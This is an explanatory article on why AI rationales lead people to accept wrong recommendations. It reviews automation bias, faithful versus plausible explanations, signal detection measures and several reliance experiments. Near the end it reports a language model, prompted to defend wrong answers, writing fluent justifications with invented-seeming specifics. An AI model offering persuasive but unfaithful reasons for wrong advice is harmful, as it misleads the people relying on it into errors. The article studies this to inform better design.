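# Why natural-language rationales lead people to accept wrong AI recommendations

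## What is overreliance, and how is it measured?

Researchers call it overreliance when a person accepts wrong advice from an AI system. In many organisations, an AI system recommends an answer or an action, and a person decides whether to accept it. Some hospitals use predictions of which patients will need readmission this way, and some courts use estimates of whether a defendant will reoffend. Since large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text, which answer in ordinary prose) came into wide use, the advice often comes with a paragraph of reasons. In many experiments, the reasons make people more likely to accept the advice, even when it is wrong.

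In an invented example, a staff officer has to pick a road for a supply convoy. An AI system recommends the northern road and explains fluently that the route is shorter, the bridge on it can carry the heaviest vehicles, and patrols have seen no enemy there for a week. But engineers closed the bridge last night, and the system's data are a day old. The officer finds the explanation sensible and sends the convoy north.

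The proposed road is the *recommendation*, the answer or action that an AI system proposes to a person who makes the final decision. The paragraph is the *rationale*, text that gives reasons for a recommendation, whether or not those reasons reflect how the system reached the recommendation. Accepting a wrong recommendation, as the officer did, is *overreliance*. Rejecting a right one is *underreliance*, which would have happened if the bridge had been open and the officer had still sent the convoy south. There are four possible outcomes, because the recommendation can be right or wrong and the person can accept or reject it.

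| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind, and notes that people also follow a system to save time or effort. Its definition includes handing a whole task to a system that should not have it. The narrower sense, accepting a wrong recommendation, is the one experimenters can count case by case.

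### Automation bias and complementary performance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. It is one possible cause of overreliance, but a person can also accept a wrong recommendation after checking it carefully and missing the fault. In older research, the cue was usually an alarm, a directive or a label, such as the "hostile" or "friendly" flag that an air-defense system attaches to an object on radar.

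Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on several years of experiments, describes two kinds of error that this bias can produce. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

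One of her experiments measured both. Eighty undergraduates did a simulated flight task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Some of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid stayed silent on six events out of 100. Participants who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and participants who had never had one missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of these six wrong directives, even though they knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not.

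In the same experiment, participants with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, so the average concealed both kinds of error. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at roughly 82% when it was 94%. Anyone who had measured only their stated opinion of the aid would have expected them to rely on it too little.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a similar pattern in medicine. In its experiment, correct software alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. Because a rationale always comes with a recommendation, it most directly encourages errors of commission. It can also lead to an error of omission, as when the officer reads three good reasons for the northern road and never looks for a fourth fact.

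The usual argument for keeping a person in the loop is that the person will catch the system's mistakes and the system will catch the person's. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines *complementary performance* as a person and an AI system together being more accurate than either alone. This standard is harder to meet than it sounds. In a study the paper cites, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with AI advice, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. The advice made people much more accurate, but using the AI's answers without human review would have been more accurate still.

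### Faithful and plausible explanations

A separate question is whether the officer's paragraph describes how the system reached its answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls an explanation *faithful* if it "accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model". An explanation is *plausible* if it looks convincing to a human reader or resembles the way people reason. If the system proposed the northern road only because the officer's request listed it first, the sentences about the bridge and the patrols would be plausible but unfaithful. Swapping the order of the two roads in the request would reveal this, because the recommendation would change even though the bridge had not.

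Testing for faithfulness is hard because nobody has a true account of the model's reasoning to compare with. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation names as decisive and checking whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that such tests suit language models. The same model can give different answers to the same input, and removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also still classify a text as positive or negative after every word that expresses a sentiment has been deleted, in which case, they note, an explanation that pointed to those words was not faithful. They call language models' explanations of their own answers highly plausible and "questionably faithful", partly because the model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer and has no separate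 record of that process.

Making rationales faithful would not necessarily stop them from misleading people, because an explanation can faithfully report the basis of a wrong answer. If the paragraph had read "northern road, because yesterday's map shows the bridge open", it would have been faithful, and the recommendation would have been just as wrong. The date on the map would have helped the officer by giving them something to check. Researchers use the term *verifiability* for the degree to which an explanation lets the reader check that the recommendation is right. Both faithful and unfaithful explanations can have it or lack it.

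### What a rationale does to accuracy

When a rationale makes people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations, whether it helps or hurts depends on how often the recommendations are right. A short derivation gives the exact condition.

Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, H the share of the right ones that people accept, and F the share of the wrong ones that they accept. In a task with two options, a person can reach the correct answer by accepting a right recommendation or by rejecting a wrong one, because the only other option is then the correct one. So:

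accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

Now add a rationale that leaves the recommendations as they were but changes H by ΔH and F by ΔF. Subtract the accuracy in the *recommendation-only condition*, the comparison group that sees the recommendation without any rationale, and what remains is:

change in accuracy = p × ΔH − (1 − p) × ΔF

With three or more options, the first formula overstates accuracy because someone who rejects a wrong recommendation may pick another wrong answer.

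Here is an example with invented numbers. An AI system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without a rationale, people accept 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. With a rationale, they accept 80% of the right ones and 62% of the wrong ones.

| Of 100 recommendations (invented figures) | Recommendation only | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 56 | 64 |
| Right, rejected (underreliance) | 24 | 16 |
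| Wrong, accepted (overreliance) | 10 | 12.4 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10 | 7.6 |
| Correct final decisions | 66 | 71.6 |

Accuracy rises by 5.6 points because there are four times as many right recommendations as wrong ones. It rises even though overreliance has gone up and the rationale raised acceptance of wrong recommendations by 12 points and of right ones by only 10. With p = 0.5, the same two increases would lower accuracy by one point, since 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1. Accuracy would not change if the system were right about 55% of the time. An experimenter can therefore make the same rationale look helpful or harmful by choosing how many wrong recommendations to include, so a reader should look for that number before the accuracy result.

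Accuracy also weights both mistakes equally, though they are seldom equally bad. Rejecting a right recommendation might delay the convoy two hours on a longer road, while accepting a wrong one might leave it stuck at a closed bridge. In the example, the rationale prevents 8 rejections of good recommendations and adds 2.4 accepted errors, so it does net harm if an accepted error is more than 8 / 2.4, or about 3.3, times as bad as a rejected good recommendation. In general, the break-even ratio is (p × ΔH) / ((1 − p) × ΔF). For a system that is right 95% of the time, with the same ΔH and ΔF, the ratio is about 16. At p = 0.5 it is below one, so the rationale does net harm even if an accepted error is slightly less bad than a rejected good recommendation.

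### Discrimination and the threshold for acceptance

Accuracy improved in the example, but people learned almost nothing from the rationale about which recommendations to believe. Signal detection theory, a method first built for detecting faint signals in noise, shows this.

The theory pictures a person who forms an impression of how sound each recommendation is. Right recommendations make a somewhat better impression on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The person accepts whatever comes out above some threshold. Two separate things then determine the person's choices: how far apart the two groups lie, and where the threshold sits. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply this to AI advice with the standard formulas:

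d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes about 0.52 and 80% about 0.84. The quantity d′ measures *discrimination*, or how well a person tells right recommendations from wrong ones. A person with d′ = 0 accepts both at the same rate. The quantity c measures the person's threshold for accepting a recommendation, and someone with a lower c accepts both right and wrong recommendations more readily.

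In the invented figures, d′ is almost unchanged, at 0.52 without the rationale and 0.54 with it, while c drops from −0.26 to −0.57. People accept more recommendations but are no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The entire 5.6-point gain in accuracy came from the lower threshold for accepting, and a memo telling officers to trust the system more might have produced the same improvement.

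Suppose instead that the rationale had helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, raising acceptance of right recommendations to 80% and cutting acceptance of wrong ones from 50% to 38%. The threshold would have stayed at c = −0.27, and d′ would have more than doubled, to 1.15. Accuracy would have reached 76.4%, and accepted errors would have fallen from 10 to 7.6.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) show in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that team accuracy alone can't settle whether an explanation works. In their experiment, 240 participants judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations improved participants' accuracy, but by making them accept the advice more often whether or not it was correct.

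A low threshold can be the best one. The appendix to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that, for people who work with automated detectors, the best threshold depends on how common true signals are, on d′, and on how good or bad each outcome is. In the invented example, if both mistakes are equally bad, the officer would do best to accept nearly everything. Accepting all 100 recommendations gives 80 correct decisions, more than in either column of the table. If accepting a wrong recommendation is four times as bad as rejecting a good one, the best threshold is neutral, at c = 0, and the rationale has pushed people further away from it.

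### How experiments count reliance

Researchers fill in the two-by-two table in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance by what people did. Four used a concurrent procedure, in which people see the recommendation along with the task and answer once. Twenty used a sequential procedure, in which people answer on their own, then see the recommendation, and may revise (some papers used both).

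The choice matters when the person would have given the AI's answer anyway. Suppose the officer had already settled on the northern road before opening the system, the system wrongly recommended the same road, and the officer kept to it. Ten of the 22 studies count this as overreliance, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Another ten leave the case out, because the recommendation didn't change the decision. These studies use two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of people who switched to the AI's answer, among those who started out wrong and got right advice. *Relative self-reliance* is the share who kept their own answer, among those who started out right and got wrong advice. Overreliance rates from the two groups of studies are therefore different quantities.

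Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions, and their results show how much the choice of denominator matters. They count only cases in which the person's own judgment opposed the AI's. In those cases, people adopted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, which gives a c of about +0.6 and indicates reluctance to take advice. But the person and the AI disagreed in only about a third of cases. If the other two thirds also count as acceptance, the study's rounded figures imply rates of roughly 82% for right advice and 55% for wrong advice. Then c falls to about −0.5, and the same people look compliant. The value of d′ also rises, from about 0.4 to about 0.8, because the rates now include what people knew before they saw any advice. A d′ therefore means little by itself, but it is useful for comparing a rationale group with a recommendation-only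 group scored in the same way.

Counting only disagreements changes the accuracy formula too. Call the person's unaided accuracy h. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent, and nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares, the model of Berger and colleagues implies:

change in accuracy = (1 − h) × p × ΔH − h × (1 − p) × ΔF

Here H and F are acceptance rates among disagreements. With h = 0.7 and p = 0.8, their weights are 0.24 and 0.14, much closer together than the 0.8 and 0.2 of the simpler formula. When the person is as accurate as the AI, the weights are equal, so a rationale that raises both rates by the same amount doesn't change accuracy. Such a rationale helps people most when they are bad at the task, and it makes people who are better than the AI less accurate.

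Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the conventional definition of overreliance. In many studies, the human-AI team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow the AI too little. Yet when researchers classify the same teams' errors, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong recommendations, and conclude that people follow the AI too much. In the invented example, too, the officer's 12.4 accepted errors are overreliance by the conventional definition, but the officer would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation.

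They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with what an ideally rational decision-maker would do with the same information. They split the person's shortfall into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases, given how often the person follows it. These correspond roughly to c and d′, but they are measured in units of payoff, so a mistake between two nearly equal options counts for little. Their criticism is fair, but the count of accepted errors is still worth knowing when one such error can strand a convoy. However, a high count doesn't prove that people should accept less of the AI's advice.

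All these measures assume that a recommendation is entirely right or wrong and that a person either accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that both assumptions fit language models poorly. A model may argue for two options and recommend neither, or suggest the right road but the wrong departure time. A user may accept its argument but not its conclusion. Over a long exchange, earlier turns may shape the user's view so much that there is no independent first answer to compare with. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how a person's answer changes from turn to turn, measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final product, and recording whether people check sources when experimenters have planted errors. Experiments that can fill in the four cells mostly avoid these problems by asking a question with a known answer and giving one recommendation. They also mostly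 recruit people with no stake in the subject. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and about half of the 22 acknowledged this as a limitation.

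## What did explanations do to reliance before language models wrote them?

Before language models, AI systems rarely explained their advice in written paragraphs. Instead, they highlighted the words in a review that most influenced their verdict, ranked the facts about a loan applicant by influence, or showed a similar past case. Researchers hoped these displays would help people notice the system's mistakes. In most experiments they didn't, and in some they led people to accept more wrong recommendations. Later work has confirmed that people's decisions are little more accurate with such explanations than with the recommendation alone. Written arguments once had to be composed by hand, but a language model can now produce one for any answer.

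### Equally matched people and AI

Bansal and colleagues asked whether explanations could help produce complementary performance. They argued that earlier studies couldn't answer this because the AI was much more accurate than the participants, as with the fake hotel reviews, so anything that made people defer to it would have raised their scores. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

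In two of the tasks, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative. Each participant judged 50 reviews with help from a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) that was right on 84% of them. In the third task, participants answered 20 logical-reasoning questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each question had four options, and the AI answered 65% of the questions correctly. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

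The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 remained in each condition after screening. They paid participants for each correct answer. On the reviews, they added a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which participants could not earn just by copying the AI, because it was right 84% of the time. Participants also learned after each item whether they had answered correctly, so they could judge how much to trust the AI.

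One group worked alone. A second saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score, such as 62.7%, without an explanation. This is a tougher comparison than the recommendation-only condition, because a classifier's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong, and the score therefore already carries a warning. The other groups saw the recommendation, the score and one of these kinds of explanation:

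- **Top answer.** The explanation supported only the recommended answer. On the reviews it consisted of coloured highlights over the words that had most influenced the classifier, as estimated by a method called LIME.
- **Top two answers.** The explanation also supported the runner-up, with the words for the opposite verdict in a second colour.
- **Adaptive.** The interface explained only the top answer when the classifier was confident, and the top two when its confidence fell below a threshold.

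The review tasks had one more group, to test whether better explanations would help. This group saw adaptive explanations in which one of the researchers had chosen the highlights by hand.

For the law-school questions, the researchers wrote the explanations in prose because they found no automated method that could explain the answers sensibly. One of them condensed the preparation book's explanation of each correct answer to two sentences at most. The book gave no arguments for the wrong options, so the researchers wrote one for each, in the same tone and at the same length. Whenever the AI recommended a wrong answer, participants in the explanation groups read a competent human argument for it. The argument was plausible but unfaithful, because it had no connection with how the classifier had reached its answer. Of the explanations in these older experiments, these arguments come closest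 to what a language model writes when it defends a mistake.

### Similar accuracy, different reliance

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) later compiled each group's average accuracy in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Their approximate figures imply that the AI improved accuracy on the book reviews by about a point more than Bansal and colleagues report.

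| Share of correct final answers (%) | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law-school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84 | 84 | 65 |
| Person alone | 82 | 87.5 | 58 |
| Recommendation and confidence score | 89 | 90.5 | 69.5 |
| Top answer explained | 88 | 92 | 68.5 |
| Top two answers explained | 87.5 | 91 | 68 |
| Adaptive, AI highlights | 88 | 92 | none |
| Adaptive, human-made explanations | 89.5 | 91 | 70 |

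Every group that had the AI's help did better than either the AI or people alone, so complementary performance was possible. But the explanations added no measurable benefit. On the beer reviews, people who saw an explanation of the AI's top answer scored 0.88, while those who saw only its confidence score scored 0.89. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant on the beer reviews (p = .24), the book reviews (p = .22) or the law-school questions (p = .64). Hand-picked highlights did no better than the ones LIME produced.

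Explaining the AI's top answer did change reliance on the beer reviews and the law-school questions. People became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. As the formula in the previous section implies, this hardly shows in overall accuracy. When the AI is right 84% of the time, one extra point of accuracy on its right recommendations offsets a loss of more than five points on its wrong ones (0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25). On the law-school questions, one extra point offsets a loss of just under two.

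The book reviews showed the opposite effect. When the AI was wrong, explaining its top answer improved accuracy by 5% over showing its confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on books, and that participants stopped following its advice after catching a few. About 30% of participants on that task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on the law-school questions. Their explanation is a guess, and it is hard to reconcile with their statement that the AI's errors overlapped with people's errors more on the book reviews than on the other tasks. Still, the result shows that the harm from an explanation varies, and it may shrink when people get quick feedback on mistakes they can recognise.

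On the law-school questions, 63% of participants rated the AI's help useful when it came with adaptive human-written explanations, compared with 45% when it came with the confidence score alone, although accuracy was practically the same. When the researchers asked participants how they had used the AI, only 17% on the review tasks mentioned using the explanations to validate its decisions, and only 2% did so on the law-school questions, where the explanations were prose arguments.

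The adaptive condition came closest to doing what explanations are supposed to do. The researchers set the confidence threshold on the review tasks to split the 50 items evenly, and seven of the classifier's eight errors fell in the low-confidence half. People who saw both answers explained on those items agreed with the AI less often, but their accuracy didn't rise. Bansal and colleagues point out that someone who doubts a recommendation still has to work out the right answer, and that the one error in the high-confidence half came with no warning. Explaining the top two answers was an early form of the two-sided explanation, which language models can now write for almost any question.

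### Other experiments and the averages across them

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran a similar comparison and found that explanations had no effect on reliance. Their 300 participants each made 50 yes-or-no judgments about people described by a short list of facts. Half judged whether a person had a high income, with an AI that was right about 84% of the time. The others judged whether a criminal defendant had reoffended within two years, with an AI that was right about 69% of the time. On each task, one group of 50 worked alone, one saw the AI's prediction and one saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was an "anchor", a rule naming a few facts that were enough to determine the AI's prediction, whatever the other facts were.

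On the income task, the prediction improved accuracy, and adding the rule made no significant difference (p = .28). On the reoffending task, neither the prediction nor the rule improved accuracy. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but the rule did not improve their ability to tell correct predictions from wrong ones, or make them follow the AI more often overall (p = .62).

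The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate why explanations raised acceptance in one but not the other, but participants may not have read the rules. People who saw them took no noticeably longer over each decision. Of the 135 participants with AI help whose comments the researchers could classify, 80 described using the facts about the person and didn't mention the AI. A short rule about age and prior offences also gives readers much less to persuade them than two sentences of argument.

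Individual experiments had produced conflicting results, so Schemmer and colleagues pooled them. From 393 articles, they kept nine that reported accuracy on classification tasks in a comparable way. These gave eleven comparisons, with 999 observations, between people who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation and people who saw only the prediction. The pooled standardized mean difference was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30), meaning that the two groups' average scores differed by 0.07 standard deviations. If participants' scores typically vary by ten percentage points around their average, that is less than one point. People who had an AI with explanations scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than people who had no AI, but nearly all of that benefit could have come from the prediction.

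The pooled value is weaker evidence than it looks. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, so two of the eleven comparisons, including the one with the greatest weight, tested a score without any reasons. This definition also excluded the experiments by Bansal and colleagues from the comparison, because every group there that had the AI's help also saw its confidence. The most favourable comparison had 15 people in the explanation group and eight in the other. Schemmer and colleagues would expect the result of a new experiment to fall between −0.59 and 0.74, a range that includes both substantial harm and substantial benefit.

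Explanations have both helped and harmed people within a single study. In a video-recognition task described in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), the AI's answers alone did not significantly improve people's speed or error rate. Adding accurate explanations did, but people given inaccurate explanations did worse than those given none.

Two of the pooled experiments also recorded how people's decisions changed. In van der Waa and colleagues' experiment, participants chose insulin doses for people with diabetes. Schemmer and colleagues report that explanations did not significantly change performance, but participants who saw them followed the AI's advice significantly more often, whether it was right or wrong. Carton and colleagues had participants judge whether online comments were toxic, with the suspicious passages highlighted. The highlights did not affect accuracy, but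 they led people to miss more toxic comments and to wrongly label fewer harmless ones as toxic. Carton and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped reading the rest of the comment.

Four years later, a larger synthesis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), drew on 27 articles to compare explained with unexplained AI advice across 7,706 participants. The gain from explanations was again small. Studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning weaker safeguards against a misleading result, tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be even smaller. The kind of explanation (influential features, similar examples, or changes that would have altered the prediction) made no significant difference. A 2024 experiment, *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, tested whether explanations teach people something they can use later.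 Participants improved equally with and without explanations while they had the AI's help, but once it was gone they performed no better than they had at the start.

### Whether the reader can check the answer

Explanations did help in some experiments. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) propose that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation.

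Their example is a maze. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person can either believe it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, solutions to NP-complete problems seem to take extremely long to find but are quick to check.

A small calculation shows how much checking is worth. Let p be the share of the AI's recommendations that are right and h the person's accuracy when working alone. If the person can always tell whether a recommendation is right, and solves the problem unaided when it is wrong, then:

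accuracy = p + (1 − p) × h

Fok and Weld imagine an image-labelling task with 1,000 possible labels and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If people could check its answers perfectly, someone who scores 80% alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with its help, and someone who scores 50% would reach 55%. The formula assumes that people do as well on the AI's failures as on everything else, which will often be too generous. Even so, a poor AI would help a little and couldn't mislead anyone. Without any checking, a person can only decide how far to trust the AI in general, which is the threshold c from the previous section.

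Most explanations that researchers had tested did not let people check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld contrast two examples that both use highlighted text. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, an AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, so the reader can see that the answer is right. Asked whether a film review is positive, an AI answers "positive" and highlights a passage praising the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible. To find that out, a person would have to read the whole review, and so do the task themselves.

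A maze path also gives only partial protection. A path that runs through a wall shows that the AI's proposal fails, but not which exit is right, so the person must still solve the maze. If the question were which of three exits is *nearest*, a path to the recommended exit would prove almost nothing, because the reader would need the shortest path to each exit. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation, however transparent, could verify the AI's answer, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet.

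Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision, but they acknowledge that faithful explanations may help people learn a system's strengths and weaknesses over time.

To test the idea against the literature, they sorted 29 combinations of study and task by whether the explanation allowed checking. In the 24 where it didn't, explanations never led to complementary performance, where the human-AI team does better than either alone, unless people could also reach it with just the recommendation and a confidence score. In the five where it did, the team achieved complementary performance every time. Both groups include written rationales, with the law-school arguments among the 24 and some form of written rationale in four of the five.

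This clean split deserves some suspicion because Fok and Weld classified experiments whose results were already public. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, so sorting studies into two groups leaves room for judgment. At least one of the five successes is also in dispute, since Bansal and colleagues list that quiz experiment, by Feng and Boyd-Graber, among the studies in which the AI did better than the team. The theory is more convincing as an explanation of why highlights fail on reviews than as a rule without exceptions.

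### Whether checking is worth the effort

A person who can check an answer may still not bother. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice between strategies. A person can engage with the task, by solving it alone or by checking the AI's answer, or can simply accept the answer, which takes no effort at the time but sometimes leads to a mistake. People weigh the effort of engaging against the risk of being wrong, mostly without noticing, and an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes engaging easy enough to be worthwhile.

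A simplified version fits in one line. If checking raises the chance of a correct answer from p to q, a correct answer is worth R, and checking costs effort worth k, then a person gains from checking when:

(q − p) × R > k

On this account, earlier experiments found no benefit because they tested cases in which k barely changed. Reading an explanation of a comprehension question takes about as much effort as answering it. Checking an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient in a photographed meal is about as hard as estimating the meal's calories. An explanation also saves little effort when the task is already easy.

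To vary how much effort the task took, Vasconcelos and colleagues had crowd workers solve mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares, each with four possible exits, only one of them correct. They simulated the AI and set it to be right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. Wrong recommendations came with a path that passed through a wall, so the mistake was always visible. Participants first practised with feedback, then worked without it.

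In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the recommended exit, and the other half also saw the proposed path highlighted on the maze. Without highlights, overreliance rose from the small mazes to the medium ones, as the researchers had predicted. Highlights made no difference on the small mazes, which were easy to solve. On the large mazes, they reduced overreliance, and accuracy rose as well. The researchers had also predicted a reduction on the medium mazes but didn't find one. They suggested afterwards that those mazes weren't hard enough.

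Next, they recruited 170 people and gave them the same path in words ("left, up, right") beside the maze. These participants accepted more wrong recommendations than the people with highlights did on medium and large mazes. At every size, they did no better than people who saw the recommended exit with no explanation. The directions specified every step, so a patient reader could have traced them to where the path hit a wall, but this took about as long as solving the maze. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two formats, though, because the highlight group came from the first study.

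Making the error more obvious reduced overreliance further. In one version, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall. In another, it continued beyond the wall in blue. None of the 15 people who saw the blue version accepted a wrong exit, though each saw only three wrong recommendations. Ordinary AI systems can't mark the exact point where their own path breaks a rule, and one that could would be able to use the same knowledge to avoid recommending that path. The result shows that people reject answers they can see are wrong, but not how to build a display that makes errors visible.

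The evidence also supported the benefit side of the account. In a fourth study, 114 people solved large mazes for one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the pay was higher. Under the inequality, one cent gives people little reason to check carefully, because with an AI that is right 80% of the time, perfect checking adds at most 0.2 to the chance of being correct. That is worth a fifth of a cent at the low rate and ten cents at the high one. In a fifth study, which Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes in plain language, workers chose between solving mazes alone for a set sum and taking less money to have the AI's help. They gave up more for help on harder mazes, and more for highlights than for written directions.

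Vasconcelos and colleagues also use this framework to explain other remedies. Forcing people to think before they see the AI's reasons, for example, prevents them from accepting its answer without effort. But few existing methods make checking an answer much easier than working it out, and Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that "maybe we need to build some".

The two theories are compatible, but they explain the failure differently. Fok and Weld attribute it to the explanation and the task, so paying people more to judge defendants would not help, because nobody can look up what a defendant will do. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute it to the person's choice about whether to check, so higher stakes might reduce overreliance even with the same maze and the same directions. To catch an error in a rationale for the northern road, an officer needs the text to include something that could expose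 it, such as the date of the last report on the bridge, and looking that up has to take less effort than planning the route again.

Neither theory explains why an explanation would *raise* acceptance of wrong answers. If people can't check an explanation, or don't think checking is worth the effort, they should accept wrong answers as often as they would with a bare recommendation. That happened with the written directions, which didn't change overreliance, but the law-school arguments increased it. A list of turns gives readers no reason to believe the exit is right unless they follow it, whereas an argument can convince someone who never tests it. Bansal and colleagues connect their results to a finding in psychology that people assume a speaker is truthful until something makes them suspicious, and an argument written in the tone of a test-preparation book gives them little reason for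 suspicion.

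## Do explanations written by language models raise acceptance of wrong answers?

Results from experiments with explanations written by language models are mostly similar to those with hand-written law-school arguments. People accept more recommendations when given reasons, including more wrong ones. But acceptance of wrong recommendations usually rises by only a few percentage points, and the statistical evidence for that rise is weaker than the researchers' summaries suggest.

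### Hard factual questions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied people who ask a chatbot something they don't know. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and in nine of those the participant submitted the same wrong answer, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7. Sixteen people are too few to estimate a rate, and there was no comparison group without explanations because ChatGPT gives reasons by default.

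They then ran a preregistered experiment, recording their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They recruited 320 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the answers of 308 after exclusions. Each person answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an invented assistant called "Theta". Theta's answer came with a paragraph of explanation, with three clickable source links, with both or with neither. Each participant saw each of these four formats twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants never learned whether an answer was correct.

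The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was right, and then why the wrong answer was right. They made the bare answers by deleting everything after the first sentence. One question asked whether a cockroach or a moon jellyfish went to space first. The researchers' answer key listed the jellyfish, in 1991. ChatGPT's explanation for the wrong answer included the name of a Soviet satellite and an exact date in 1961 for the first cockroach flight.

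| Participants who gave Theta's answer (no source links) | Bare answer | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | +11.0 points |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | +4.6 points |

Without an explanation, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong because of how the researchers chose the questions. They drafted 32 from children's books of strange facts, tried them on 50 people who had no help, and kept 12 that fewer than half got right. Many participants would therefore have leaned towards the wrong option before seeing Theta's answer. Some of the 78.2% were agreeing with their own first guess, but the researchers can't separate them from people who changed their minds, because nobody answered before seeing the advice. Agreement with wrong answers also had less room to rise because it started high.

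Subtracting the share of participants who chose the wrong option when Theta was right from the share who chose it when Theta was wrong removes most of the effect of that lean. Without explanations, the shares were 32.8% and 78.2%, a difference of about 45 points. With explanations, they were 21.8% and 82.8%, a difference of 61 points. Explanations gave Theta's answers more influence whether they were right or wrong, though more of the increase came when Theta was right.

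People accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones, so d′ was negative, at about −0.33 with bare answers and −0.17 with explanations. The threshold c fell from about −0.61 to −0.86 when explanations were added. Average accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7%, still below the 50% expected from chance. An assistant that was right more than half the time would have produced higher accuracy and a larger gain.

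Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They report a test of agreement for right answers (p = .002) but no separate test for wrong ones. They also found that the effect of explanations on accuracy depended significantly on whether the AI was right. That result would appear even if explanations had raised acceptance of right answers and had no effect on acceptance of wrong ones.

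If the 308 responses in each cell are treated as independent, the 4.6-point rise has a rough range of −2 to +11 points. The evidence is stronger in the half of the experiment that included source links, where the explanation raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. Averaged over both halves, the rise is 6.7 points, with a rough range of 2 to 11, so the effect is probably real on these questions. The true uncertainty is larger than this range because all the responses concern the same 12 questions. Three of the 12 wrong-answer explanations contradicted themselves, which may have lowered the average.

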